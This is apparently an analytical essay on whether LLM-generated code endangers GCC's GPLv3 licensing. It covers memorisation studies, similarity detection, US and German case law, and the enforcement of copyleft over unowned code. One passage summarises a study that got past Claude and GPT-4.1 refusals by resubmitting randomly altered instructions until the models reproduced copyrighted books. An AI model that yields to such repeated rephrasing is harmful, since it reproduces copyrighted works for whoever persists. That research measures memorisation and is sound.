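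These terms are still useful where the provider might have rights. In the UK, a court could treat the provider as the author, and an assignment could then give the user the copyright. FSFE reports that Ukraine has created a separate right in computer-generated output, which can belong to the developers of the generating program or to its lawful users. A provider there could have this right to transfer, although it isn't an ordinary copyright. In either country, the terms can't give the user rights in code that the model copied from a third party.

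Provider terms can also restrict what users do with the output, even if nobody owns it. The Linux Foundation's *Guidance Regarding Use of Generative AI Tools for Open Source Software Development* tells contributors to make sure such restrictions don't conflict with the project's licence. For example, a provider might allow only non-commercial use of its output. A programmer who submitted that output to GCC, which anyone may use commercially, could break their contract with the provider and might not have the right to submit the code under GPLv3.

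The Linux Foundation also says that if the output includes someone else's copyrighted material, contributors should confirm that they have permission to use it and pass on the licence information. This is sensible advice for a contributor who knows the material is there. The foundation mentions that some tools can flag or suppress output that resembles existing code, which would give the person signing some evidence.

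## Checking whether generated code copies existing code

GCC can't enforce GPLv3 on code that nobody owns. If a model copied code from somebody else's program, GCC could be sued, or its developers could have to rewrite that code and whatever they have since built on it. These two problems need different evidence, though people often confuse them. A contributor's saved prompts and drafts can show how much of a patch a person wrote, but not whether the model's part already exists in another project.

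### How a model comes to repeat its training data

A model learns to predict the next token of its training text, so if a passage appears in hundreds of files, the model can learn to reproduce it token by token. Anyone who then prompts the model with the opening of the passage, or something close to it, may get the rest. Researchers call this memorisation.

The user gets no sign that a model has copied existing code. Copied code appears in the same way as new code, without its author's name or licence, and it compiles and passes tests at least as well. The model may also rename variables to suit the surrounding file. A programmer would recognise the copy only if they knew the original.

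*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo et al., 2026) uses a standard scale of copying. The scale runs from code that is identical except for spacing and comments, through copies with changed names and copies with some changed statements, to code that does the same thing but is written differently. Code that shares only an approach with the original probably doesn't infringe copyright. But most studies count only near-exact matches, so they miss some partly rewritten code that a court might still treat as a copy.

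### The Copilot and book studies

GitHub (2021) ran the study that Albert cited to show that copying is rare. Nearly 300 employees used an early version of Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, in their daily work, and it made 453,780 suggestions in Python. GitHub looked for suggestions that shared a run of at least 60 "words" (about six average lines of code) with the training data, counting every bracket and punctuation mark as a word. GitHub found 473 and then removed near-duplicates, long repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, and obvious ways of doing common tasks. It called the remaining 41 cases, about 0.009% of all suggestions, "recitations".

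The percentage makes the risk look smaller than it is, because each user got over a thousand suggestions a week. GitHub also gave the rate as one recitation per ten weeks of use, or about five a year. The filter ignored matches shorter than 60 words and would have missed many copies with changed names. GCC's maintainers may accept a 14-line generated fix, which could easily contain a six-line copy.

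On the GCC mailing list (2026), Albert argued that almost all 41 cases were boilerplate and standard idioms, which copyright doesn't protect. Every case did appear in at least ten files, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. But GitHub had already removed standard lists and obvious solutions before counting the 41. Popular text can also be copyrighted. The passage that appeared most often in Copilot's training data, over 700,000 times, was the GNU General Public License, whose copyright the FSF holds.

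Wakely answered on the GCC mailing list that "the people selling you the tool tell you the tool is fine". This is a reasonable worry, though GitHub published the matching passages so that outsiders could classify them differently. A bigger problem is that the study describes an autocomplete tool from 2021, while programmers now ask agents for whole patches.

As a counterexample, Wakely cited a 2026 paper by Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues. *Extracting books from production language models* tested four commercial models on thirteen books in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book, told it to continue exactly as in the original, and kept asking for more. Counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1.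 Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the instruction until one worked, which took 258 attempts for Claude and 5,179 for GPT-4.1. Most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less.

Another participant objected on the GCC mailing list that these prompts had asked for verbatim text, and doubted that the LLM was to blame. The objection is a good reason not to treat the results as a measure of how often models copy, especially since the researchers mostly chose books that another model had memorized, according to earlier work. But the paper does show that models can reproduce long works under copyright, which is the point Wakely cited it for.

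### Copying when nobody asks for it

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) found that up to 15% of the text in chatbots' answers to ordinary requests, such as writing a letter or a tutorial, overlapped with snippets from the internet. Text that people wrote for the same tasks overlapped far less. Many of the overlapping snippets are harmless stock phrases, though, and code needs to be tested separately.

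*LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) sets a standard for when generated code is too similar to existing code to be a coincidence. To set it, the researchers had one model complete functions from its training data and functions it had almost certainly never seen, then compared how closely its answers matched the originals. They then applied the standard to 14 popular models. Even for the top performers, 0.88% to 2.01% of the output was "strikingly similar" to existing open-source code. Most models gave no licence information when that code was copyleft, so asking a model where its code came from is a weak check.

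Those models are now old. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 much newer ones. Each model received written specifications of 186 existing programs and had to build each program from scratch, without internet access. The study split the generated code into overlapping runs of 12 tokens and counted how many also occurred in the original program. For Claude Fable 5, the overlap exceeded 50% on 30 programs, including 13 where it exceeded 75% and one where it reached 98%. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 had nearly as many programs with high overlap.

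Twelve tokens is only about a line of code, and a specification that fixes function names will force some overlap. But eight of the other models worked from the same specifications and never passed 50%, so the specifications can't explain the high figures. Those figures are the best evidence for Wakely's worry, because nobody had asked the models to copy anything. They probably overstate the risk for GCC, because these models were rebuilding public programs, while a GCC patch usually adds something that doesn't exist yet.

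*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested models on changes to 140 open-source Python projects, a task closer to writing patches. Given the first 40% of a passage from a real change, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 19.2% of the passages almost word for word. Three other Claude models completed between 4.9% and 15.1%, and the GPT, GLM and Kimi models completed at most 1.7%.

The same ten models also worked normally, writing each change from a description. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of their solutions closely matched the developers' own patch, by a slightly looser standard. Some of those matches must be coincidences, since a small fix often has only one sensible form. A model can apparently have code memorised and still write something else, since for the 27 passages that Opus 5.5 had completed exactly, its normal solutions contained on average only 20% of the same lines.

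This problem will not necessarily fade as models improve. In Ding's test, the overlap for Claude Opus 4.6 never exceeded 34%, while the newer Opus 4.8 passed 50% on 24 programs. Because overlap varies so much between models, maintainers also have a reason to want the model's name in an "Assisted-by" tag, even if a note on how the contributor used it is more informative in other ways.

### Where copied compiler code would come from

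Albert thought the legal risk to GCC was very low because a model would mostly repeat GCC itself or other free compilers with compatible licences. None of these studies tested GCC patches, but Cuadron and Gupta's results give his view some support, since they show that models can memorise code from the project they are working on. Their test compared the output only with that project's code, so it couldn't measure how often models reproduce code from elsewhere.

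The main exception Albert allowed was code under version 2 of the GPL alone. GPLv2 requires anyone who distributes a program containing such code to license the whole program under GPLv2, without further restrictions. GPLv3 likewise requires the whole program to be under GPLv3, and it adds conditions that GPLv2 lacks. For example, a company that sells a consumer device containing GPLv3 software must generally give buyers what they need to install a modified version. Nobody can therefore distribute one compiler in a way that satisfies both licences. If the owner chose "version 2 or any later version", however, GCC can use the code under version 3.

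Albert's example was Open64, an old compiler that few people use. OpenJDK is a more important example because the compilers in its Java virtual machine are under GPLv2 only and its developers are still working on them. The Linux kernel is also GPLv2-only, and it contains a lot of C code for hashing, sorting and handling sets of bits, which compilers also need to do. A model could also reproduce code from a public repository that has no licence, and GCC would have no permission to distribute that code.

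Code under a GPL-compatible licence still comes with conditions. LLVM, the most likely outside source of compiler code, uses the Apache 2.0 licence with exceptions. GCC, a GPLv3 program, could include LLVM code, but as Xu and colleagues point out, Apache 2.0 requires people who redistribute code to keep attribution notices and state what they modified. The MIT and BSD licences also require people to keep the copyright notice. Albert's remedy of adding the attribution later works only if somebody notices the copy.

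Even copying within GCC can create a licensing problem. The special exception that lets proprietary programs include GCC's runtime libraries doesn't cover most of the compiler. If a model copied forty lines from the compiler into one of those libraries, GCC would need the copyright owner to extend the exception to those lines. The FSF could do this for code it owns, but not for code from contributors who used the DCO.

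Albert's claim is therefore fairly strong for a patch that mostly calls GCC's internal functions, which hardly any other program has, but much weaker for a new, self-contained routine that could belong in any large C or C++ program.

### What a reviewer can check

GCC avoids most of this checking by declining long generated patches, but it accepts generated tests of any length, and other projects accept more. The quickest way for a reviewer to check a 200-line generated test is to put an unusual comment, error message or number from it into a code search engine. This can find an exact copy in a minute, but it won't find a copy whose comments and names have changed, or one from code that the search engine doesn't cover.

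Similarity tools are more thorough. Gurioli and colleagues describe Winnowing, the method behind MOSS, a widely used plagiarism detector:

1. The tool strips out comments and spacing, then cuts the code into short overlapping pieces, such as every run of five characters.
2. It turns each piece into a number.
3. It looks at these numbers a few at a time, for instance in groups of four, and keeps the smallest in each group as a fingerprint.
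4. It compares the fingerprints with those of other programs. With these settings, any matching stretch of eight characters or more produces at least one fingerprint in common, and a copied function produces many.

A changed variable name alters only the fingerprints near it, so the method still works after some renaming, but it works poorly on restructured code. It also slows down as the collection grows, which makes it impractical for training sets with billions of pieces of code. Gurioli and colleagues built a faster version that uses a small neural network to pick the 100 most likely sources and then fingerprints only those. In a test on 100,000 snippets, it matched or beat ordinary Winnowing on fragments of 30 tokens or more. But it can trace a model's output only if the model's developer makes the training data available, and developers of commercial models generally don't.

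A GCC reviewer could fingerprint long generated patches and compare them with local copies of likely sources, such as LLVM, OpenJDK and the Linux kernel, rather than search all existing code. This would miss copying from obscure code, but it would cover the most plausible conflicts with little effort.

Some providers check the output themselves. GitHub Copilot can compare its suggestions with public code, but *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (2025) warns that this might miss partial matches and doesn't suit open-source development. A good GCC patch repeats lines from GCC, which are public, so the filter would keep flagging legitimate code. In a 2021 study, GitHub predicted a little over one alert per user per week, of which only about 17% would be real cases of copying.

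No text-based tool will catch everything. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, compared four open models with earlier versions that had not yet trained on particular code, or had seen less of it. They ran the original functions and the generated ones on the same inputs. For between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions, the model with the extra training produced code that behaved like the original but had different text, while the earlier version could not reproduce the behavior. Text comparison missed over 90% of the functions that this method flagged. This should concern GCC less than a company with a secret trading algorithm, because copyright doesn't protect what a function does. It matters to GCC if the generated code also keeps the original's distinctive structure.

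When a tool finds a match, the reviewer still has to find out whose code it is, because people often republish code under the wrong licence. *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?* (2025) cites research that found licence inconsistencies in every training dataset it examined, even though their builders had selected code by licence. The match may also be a coincidence. Independent creation isn't infringement in the United States, but that defence is hard to argue when the model probably trained on the matching code.

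A clean result makes copying less likely without ruling it out, and GCC could reasonably ask for one with a long generated test.

### Where Doe v. GitHub stands

In 2022, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex, an OpenAI system for writing code. One alleged that when Copilot was given the first few lines of their GPLv3 code, it produced the rest almost unchanged. The programmers relied heavily on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids removing or altering copyright notices and similar information.

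The trial judge dismissed most of the other claims in May 2023, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. The section 1202(b) claim failed in 2024 because the programmers hadn't shown that the tools were likely to produce work identical to theirs, as Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed* (2024) reported. The judge let the programmers continue with their claim that the companies had breached open-source licences.

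The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the section 1202(b) claim in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026) on 16 September 2026. The court accepted that the programmers faced enough risk of harm to sue. But it held that Copilot and Codex don't "remove or alter" the notices on an existing copy, because the tools create new works that never had those notices. The court refused to consider a separate argument about the code that went into the models, because the programmers had forfeited it.

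The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the ruling a big win for programmers and internet users because it stopped a narrow provision from becoming a new source of liability (Mullin, 2026, *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*).

The ruling gives GCC only limited help. It makes one kind of claim over missing notices harder to bring, but the programmers never sued for ordinary copyright infringement, which is the claim GCC would face if it distributed forty copied lines. The judges called the output "new works" when interpreting a rule about notices, so they didn't decide whether copied output is lawful. The appeal also did not address the licence claim, which is closer to what copyleft developers care about.

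Courts elsewhere may be stricter. Ahmed and colleagues mention a German ruling that both a model's output and the text memorised inside the model can be infringing copies. The ruling was under appeal when they wrote. Neither the German case nor *Doe v. GitHub* involves a project that unknowingly distributed a copy made by a model.

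## Enforcing GPLv3 when some of the code has no copyright

If GCC distributes copied code, the owner of that code can sue. Code that nobody owns raises the question of whether GCC's copyright owners can still sue a company that breaks GPLv3. The lechynte.srht.site post argued that a contribution without a human author weakens the whole chain of enforcement. The wording of the licence and the steps of an ordinary US copyright case suggest that such a contribution does weaken enforcement, but much less than the post claimed.

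### Where GPLv3 relies on copyright

The Free Software Foundation based the main definitions in section 0 of GPLv3 on copyright. The license defines "the Program" as "any copyrightable work licensed under this License". A file with no human author isn't copyrightable, so it can't be the Program on its own. A compiler that contains such a file can still qualify as the Program, because a work can be copyrightable even if some of its lines aren't.

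GPLv3 also defines "modify" and "propagate" to cover only acts that need copyright permission. "Propagate" excludes running the program or changing a private copy. "Convey", GPLv3's word for distribution, means propagating a work so that other people can make or receive copies. A company that sells a function nobody owns isn't doing any of these things in GPLv3's sense, since it doesn't need anyone's permission.

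The later sections depend on those definitions:

- Section 2 grants rights "for the term of copyright on the Program". Unowned code has no such term.
- Under section 5(c), anyone who conveys a modified version must license "the entire work, as a whole" under GPLv3. This is the core of copyleft. It reaches every part of the work, but only if the person needed permission for some of it.
- Section 8 ends the rights of people who break the terms. First-time violators get their rights back if they fix the problem within 30 days of a copyright holder's notice. Nobody can send that notice for unowned code.
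- Section 9 lets anyone receive and run the program without accepting the licence. People accept it by modifying or propagating the program, which would otherwise infringe copyright.
- Section 10 gives each recipient a licence from the "original licensors". Unowned code has no licensor, and its recipients don't need a licence.

Section 5(c) helps GCC more than the other sections do. A company that distributes a modified GCC needs permission for the human-written code, and it gets that permission only if it releases the source of the whole compiler, including any unowned lines. Copyleft therefore still works on unowned code as long as people distribute it with code that has an owner.

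### The exception for runtime libraries

The exception that lets closed programs include parts of GCC's runtime libraries also relies on copyright. The Free Software Foundation wrote it because it thought that requiring those programs to use the GPL would backfire, according to its *GCC Runtime Library Exception Rationale and FAQ*.

SPDX's *GCC Runtime Library exception 3.1* (2009) lets people distribute the compiled program on terms of their choice only if they used an "Eligible Compilation Process". Compiling with GCC alone qualifies, as does compiling without any part of GCC, but compiling with GCC and a closed plugin that does some of the core work does not.

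Suppose a company writes a closed optimiser, plugs it into GCC and uses the combination to compile a game. The game contains GCC library code and the exception no longer applies, so the company would have to release the game under the GPL. The FSF wanted to discourage such plugins. It also worried about closed programs that only read data GCC had saved to disk, because it might have struggled to argue that the GPL covered them. The exception therefore protects GCC where the compiler's copyright might not.

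This works only because somebody holds the copyright on the library code inside the game. If the game uses just two library routines and an LLM wrote both, the company can include them without permission, and the condition can't be enforced. A few hundred lines without copyright could matter more in a runtime library than in the compiler, since a compiled program may contain only a small part of the library.

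The GCC Runtime Library Exception covers files with a notice "placed by the copyright holder", and a wholly generated file has no copyright holder. This doesn't hurt ordinary users, who don't need an exception for code they may copy anyway, but the FSF would lose some leverage over closed plugins. A project that wanted a looser rule for its other code could still reasonably keep GCC's strict rule for its runtime libraries.

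### A copyright case in the United States

Suppose a company sells a closed compiler that contains GCC code. The FSF can sue over the code that contributors assigned to it. Only the contributor or their employer can sue over code submitted under the DCO. Each owner can sue without the others, but nobody can sue over the code that has no copyright.

In December 2008, the FSF sued Cisco over GCC and other GNU programs in Cisco's Linksys products, and the two sides settled in May 2009. At the time, GCC still let contributors put their changes in the public domain. Unowned code in the compiler evidently didn't stop the FSF from suing or getting a settlement, but no judge ruled on whether it mattered.

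**Registration.** In *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the owner of a US work can't sue for infringement until the Copyright Office has registered the claim or refused it. If the owner registers within five years of publication, the court presumes that the copyright is valid unless the defendant shows otherwise. An owner who registers before the copying starts, or within three months of publication, can also ask for legal fees and statutory damages, which don't require proof of a financial loss.

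The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) refers to the Office's March 2023 guidance on registering works that include AI-generated material. Under that guidance, applicants must disclose such material if there is more than a trivial amount of it, and exclude it from their claim. Applicants already routinely exclude code that they published earlier or that belongs to somebody else.

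If an applicant doesn't disclose the AI-generated material, a defendant can challenge the registration. Under section 411(b) of the copyright statute, a registration that contains wrong information can't support a lawsuit if the applicant knew the information was wrong and the Copyright Office would have refused registration had it known the truth. In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an honest mistake about the facts or the law doesn't count as knowledge.

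If a contributor hid their use of an LLM, the FSF's registration would therefore probably survive. The FSF would be in a worse position if GCC's history contained hundreds of "Assisted-by" tags and the FSF's registration application mentioned none of them. It is harder to say whether the Office would have refused the claim, because it might have asked the FSF to narrow it instead.

Next, the owner has to prove that the company copied. If the product is closed, the owner may have only the executable at first, and has to search it for telltale error messages, function names and bugs until the court orders the company to hand over its source code. Unowned lines can help prove copying. If the closed compiler has the same misspelled warning as an LLM-written function in GCC, that suggests the company had GCC's source, even though copying that function was lawful.

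The court then applies the *Altai* test, comparing only what copyright protects. It would also have to filter out the lines an LLM wrote.

The owner may have to do most of this sorting. After losing to World Programming in Europe, SAS Institute also sued it in the United States. World Programming produced evidence that much of the material SAS claimed wasn't protectable. The trial judge held a hearing on what was left and dismissed the copyright claims after SAS didn't adequately separate the protected parts. The Federal Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that result in 2023. A company accused of copying GCC could do the same by pointing to tagged commits and asking the FSF to show what people had written.

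A German case that didn't involve AI failed on a similar point. Christoph Hellwig, a Linux kernel developer, claimed that VMware had combined Linux code with its closed ESXi software in breach of GPLv2. A Hamburg court dismissed *Hellwig v. VMware* in 2016 because Hellwig hadn't shown precisely enough which code he had written, that copyright protected it, and that VMware's product used it. He had pointed to the kernel's Git history, but the judges wouldn't search through it for him. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2019. Neither court decided whether VMware had broken the GPL.

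The FSF is better placed than Hellwig was because it owns large parts of GCC outright. A contributor who used the DCO is much closer to Hellwig's position. Until recently, a commit under a developer's name was decent evidence that the developer had written it. A developer who used an LLM may have to show which lines in their commits they wrote.

The company could admit that it copied protected code and argue that GPLv3 gave it permission. The leading US decision on this argument is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen ran a free software project for controlling model trains, and Matthew Katzer's company copied some of its files into a commercial product without the authors' names and other notices that the licence required. The trial judge thought this was at most a breach of contract.

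The Federal Circuit disagreed. The licence gave permission "provided that" users met its terms, and the court held that these words made the terms conditions of the permission. Someone who ignored them had no permission and could be liable for infringement. GPLv3 uses the same words in sections 4, 5 and 6, so *Jacobsen* is a strong precedent for enforcing it on the lines that somebody owns. It doesn't help with unowned lines, because nobody needs permission to copy them.

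If the owner wins, the court can order the company to stop distributing the protected code, but it doesn't have to. After Jacobsen's successful appeal, the trial judge refused a preliminary injunction because there was too little evidence of harm, and the parties settled in 2010. The court wouldn't normally order the company to publish its source code, so the company can choose between complying with GPLv3 and removing the protected code.

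The owner can also claim its losses and the company's profits from the infringement. Losses are hard to show for a free compiler, and the company can argue that its profits came from the unowned parts or from its own work. Statutory damages avoid this problem. They normally run from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Because the court awards them per work, not per line, the award wouldn't automatically fall by a tenth if a tenth of the code had no owner.

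### Three companies copy the same component

A hypothetical GCC component has 10,000 lines. People wrote 9,000 of them, and the FSF owns the copyright in those lines. AI generated the other 1,000 from short prompts, and no one owns the copyright in them. Each company in this example sells a closed-source product in the United States.

A court would protect only some of the 9,000 human-written lines. In the earlier example of an 80-line function, 35 lines survived filtering. At that rate, about 3,900 of the 9,000 lines would survive. If people had written the whole component, about 4,400 lines would survive. The FSF therefore loses roughly 440 protected lines because an LLM wrote part of the component, while ordinary filtering removes more than 5,000 of the human-written lines.

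The first company takes all 10,000 lines. The FSF's case is almost as strong as it would be without the generated code. The company can't ship the component without the human-written lines, and its permission to use those depends on releasing the whole work under GPLv3. It can publish everything, including the 1,000 unowned lines, or stop distributing the protected code. It could also remove the human-written code and keep the rest, but a tenth of a component, scattered over many files, probably wouldn't be much use.

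The second company takes only a 400-line file that an LLM wrote. The FSF can't enforce GPLv3 on that file, so the company can sell it in a closed compiler and keep its changes secret, even if the file has a GPLv3 notice at the top. The main uncertainty is whether the file really has no copyright. If the model copied part of it from human-written code elsewhere in GCC, the FSF could still own the copyright in that part.

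The third company takes 1,200 lines, 300 of which nobody owns. The FSF can sue over the other 900, and about 390 of those would survive filtering at the same rate. That is probably enough for a good claim, especially if those lines include something distinctive. If people had written all 1,200 lines, about 525 would have survived, so the FSF has lost a quarter of its protected material in this case, compared with a tenth across the whole component.

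The third company can also stop infringing more easily, by rewriting the 900 human-written lines without copying them and keeping the 300 generated ones. It can then carry on selling a closed product, though the FSF could still claim for past infringement.

The average share of unowned code is therefore a poor guide to any particular dispute. The outcome depends on which lines the company took and whether it could have got something useful without taking any human-written code.

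### How unowned code builds up

The share of unowned code could grow over time, though ten percent may sound high for a project that has only started to see LLM-written patches. Suppose the component stays at 10,000 lines and contains no unowned code at first. Each year, developers replace 5% of the lines, chosen at random, and 30% of the new lines have no owner. All three numbers are invented.

In the first year, developers replace 500 lines, and 150 of the new ones are unowned. In the second year they add another 150, but they also replace 5% of the first 150, which leaves about 293. In general, 0.95^t of the original lines remain after t years. Everything else is newer, and 30% of it is unowned:

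unowned share after t years = 0.3 × (1 − 0.95^t)

This gives about 12% after 10 years and 19% after 20. The share keeps rising, but ever more slowly, and never passes 30%, because old generated lines disappear at the same rate as old human-written ones.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that 30% of new lines have no owner. If 80% had no owner, the unowned share of the code would be about 32% after 10 years and 51% after 20. The share would also reach its limit sooner in a growing component, since more of the code would be new.

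The formula leaves out how the lines are distributed, which may matter more than how many there are. After 10 years, the component has about 1,200 lines with no copyright. If they are spread evenly, about 350 of any 400 consecutive lines are human-written, so a company that copies those 400 can't easily avoid a copyright claim. If they are all in three separate files, the company can copy all three without following the GPL.

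In a real project, small fixes would leave generated lines scattered through old files, and new features would often add whole generated files. GCC's rule allows only short generated fixes in the compiler, so it should mostly prevent whole generated files from building up. The FSF would still have to deal with scattered lines when it registers a release, and it would find them much harder to identify and exclude than whole files.

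### Whether generated code voids the licence

The U.S. Copyright Office confirmed in 2025 that including AI-generated material in a larger human-written work doesn't prevent copyright in the larger work. The owners of the human-written parts keep their copyright and can still set conditions on those parts. It therefore doesn't follow that accepting some AI-generated code voids GPLv3 for the whole program.

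The GNU Project has dealt with the same question for code that US federal employees write as part of their jobs. That code has no copyright in the United States. Fogel (2011) pointed out in *Can OSI specify that public domain is open source?* that the government sometimes cannot use a licence at all. The GNU Project therefore says in its licence FAQ that a program written entirely by federal employees can't be released under the GPL.

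The FAQ gives a different answer when federal employees improve a program already under the GPL. Their improvements are in the public domain, but "the improved version, as a whole, is still covered by the GNU GPL". The GNU Project sees no problem with this. The FAQ also says people may take public-domain code out of a GPL program and use it freely, if they can identify it and separate it from the rest.

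Hasler (2008) explained in *public domain vs GPL*, a post to a GNU mailing list, that combining public-domain works with GPL code can't violate the GPL because public-domain works carry no restrictions. This reasoning follows directly from how copyright treats works with unprotected parts, although the post has no legal authority and the FAQ is the view of the GPL's publisher, which naturally wants the licence to be robust.

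Federal employees' code is an imperfect comparison for AI-generated code because it has a known author, as did the public-domain patches GCC used to accept, and because the government may still hold copyright in it abroad. These differences affect whether GCC should accept generated code, but they don't explain how generated code could remove the copyright from the code around it.

The Software Freedom Conservancy also warns against concluding that LLMs are "copyright-washing-machines that ruin copyleft", and recommends copyleft licences even for generated work. That recommendation is hard to reconcile with FSFE's view that nobody can attach licence terms to uncopyrightable code. A GPLv3 notice on such code is still useful if part of it turns out to have a human author, or if a foreign court finds an owner. In the United States, the notice wouldn't bind someone who copied only the unowned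 part.

The strong claim comes closer to the truth in two situations. One is when an LLM wrote almost all of the program. If the human contribution is a few comments and a build script, a competitor can quickly replace those and copy the rest. The other is when the owner registered the copyright while knowingly concealing generated code. A court could then throw out a lawsuit over the whole program, including the human-written parts. The owner would have caused this problem by making a false statement, and might be able to fix it with a new registration, but could lose statutory damages for copying that had already begun.

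No company accused of copying code is known to have argued, in a case from 2025 or 2026, that an AI wrote the code and that nobody owned it. Companies have an obvious reason to try this defence, but without a case it is hard to say how much it would add to the cost of a lawsuit.

### Weaker bargaining power

According to the National Law Review, disputes over open-source licences don't usually reach court, because the groups that enforce these licences often work out a solution with the company involved. The copyright owner's position in those talks depends on what would happen if the talks failed.

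Rijo (2026) writes in *Harald Welte wins European SFS Award* that without enforcement, the duty to share source code "is a request". Welte, who helped lead the Linux kernel's firewall project, Netfilter, made the threat of enforcement credible. He founded gpl-violations.org in 2004 to pursue companies that ignored the GPL, and took some of them to court. FSFE's president credits this work with making OpenWrt, a free operating system for routers, possible.

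Welte was enforcing the licence on code from a project he helped to write. If the FSF writes to the third company about its 1,200 lines, the company's lawyer can ask which of those lines an LLM wrote, how the FSF knows, and whether it disclosed them when it registered GCC. The FSF may have good answers, but finding them could take weeks of searching through old commits, and a small project without a lawyer might give up.

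The company faces uncertainty too. If it wrongly assumes that a file is unowned, it has infringed somebody's copyright, and the mistake won't excuse it. Many companies would rather publish some source code than take that risk, so those enforcing the license keep some bargaining power.

Companies could use GCC's "Assisted-by" tags, which help the FSF with registration, to look for code they might take freely. A tag doesn't prove that a patch has no owner, since the contributor may have rewritten much of it. Leaving out the tags to keep companies uncertain would hurt GCC more than it helped, because GCC would then be as uncertain as everyone else about what it could enforce.

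### Whether contract law could fill the gap

A copyright claim requires a copyright, but people can make contracts about almost anything, including code without one. If GPLv3 is also a contract, perhaps somebody could enforce its terms on that code.

The main test of the GPL as a contract is *Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio*. In 2018 the Conservancy bought a Vizio television that ran Linux and other GPL software. It asked for the source code, found Vizio's responses inadequate and sued in a California state court in October 2021. It argues that Vizio's contract with the developers was partly for the benefit of people who buy the televisions, and that a buyer can therefore enforce it without owning any of the code.

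Vizio moved the case to federal court, arguing that the GPL is only a copyright licence. A federal judge sent it back to state court in May 2022, as *SFC v. Vizio remanded back to California state courts* reports. In December 2023 the state court ruled that federal copyright law didn't override the contract claim and refused to decide the case in Vizio's favour without a trial, according to DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024).

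In December 2025 the judge held that GPLv2 doesn't require Vizio to ensure that the television still works properly after buyers reinstall modified software. The Software Freedom Conservancy said in *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025) that it had never claimed this. In February 2026 the judge found that a jury would have to resolve disputed facts, including some about what the licence was meant to do. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026) gave August 2026 as the trial date. In early December the Software Freedom Conservancy (2026) still listed the case as ongoing, with a trial in "late 2026", and no verdict has turned up.

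A win for the Conservancy would help with the first company in the example. A customer who bought its closed compiler could demand the source code of the whole component without proving who wrote which lines, so Hellwig's problem wouldn't arise. The remedy would also be better. In *The story of the Vizio lawsuit*, the Conservancy's compliance director explains that it is asking for "specific performance", an order that Vizio hand over the source code, rather than money or an injunction.

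But the case concerns GPLv2 and the related LGPL, and a trial court's decision wouldn't bind other courts. Baker Botts also expects the Conservancy to have trouble showing that it was harmed, though the court could order specific performance instead of damages.

A win wouldn't help much against the second company, which took only the unowned file. Under section 9 of GPLv3, people accept the licence by modifying or propagating a covered work, both defined as acts that need copyright permission. Taking the unowned file needed no such permission, so the company never accepted the licence. Even if it had accepted GPLv3 earlier by distributing a modified GCC, a separate product containing only unowned code isn't a "covered work". The contract would have the same limits as copyright because the FSF wrote them into its terms.

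There may also be no exchange to support a contract. *SFC v Vizio Complaint* (2021), a commentary on the lawsuit, explains that most contracts come from an exchange, such as cleaning somebody's carpets for $100. The Conservancy presents the GPL as an exchange in which users take on duties in return for permission to copy and change the software. But anyone is already free to copy an unowned file, so it is hard to see what GCC's developers would be giving them.

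In its other argument, the Conservancy says that Vizio's televisions included a menu offering source code on request, and that a Conservancy employee accepted the offer. If a company promises to supply the source of a whole product, that promise could cover even unowned code, because it doesn't depend on GPLv3's definitions. But a company that set out to take free code for a closed compiler would have no reason to make that offer.

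US courts have sometimes enforced contracts over material without copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a customer bought telephone listings on a disc and resold access to them online, although he had agreed to terms that limited him to non-commercial use. A federal appeals court assumed that nobody held copyright in the listings and enforced the terms anyway. Other courts are less willing to enforce such contracts. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York held that copyright law overrode the contract claim of Genius, a lyrics website that had accused Google of copying its transcriptions.

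*ProCD* wouldn't be easy to apply to GCC. Zeidenberg had to accept the terms on his screen before he could use the software, whereas GPLv3 lets people receive and run a program without accepting anything. GCC could require people to accept an agreement before downloading, but section 10 forbids distributors from further restricting the rights GPLv3 grants, and GCC includes code from many owners who contributed on those terms. Anyone who got the 400-line file from another website wouldn't have accepted that agreement anyway.

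## Rules other free software projects have chosen

Other free software projects face the same unsettled law as GCC, but their rules range from a complete ban on LLM output to no special rule. Many bans are based only on poor quality or overworked reviewers and have no bearing on GPLv3. The relevant projects here are those that give copyright as a reason for their ban, or that accept LLM output despite the copyright questions.

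### Declining all of it

The Linux distribution Gentoo has one of the broadest bans. *Proposed "AI" policies* (zyxhere, 2025) quotes its rule, which forbids any content created "with the assistance of" AI tools that process natural language. Gentoo will reconsider if somebody makes a case for a tool that raises no copyright, ethical or quality concerns. A court ruling on who owns LLM output therefore wouldn't be enough to lift the ban.

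QEMU lets one kind of computer run software built for another. Its developers decline contributions that they believe "include or derive from AI generated content". Open Source Says No, a catalogue of such bans, lists that wording as last checked on 12 October 2026. GCC's rule is very similar but applies only to legally significant contributions.

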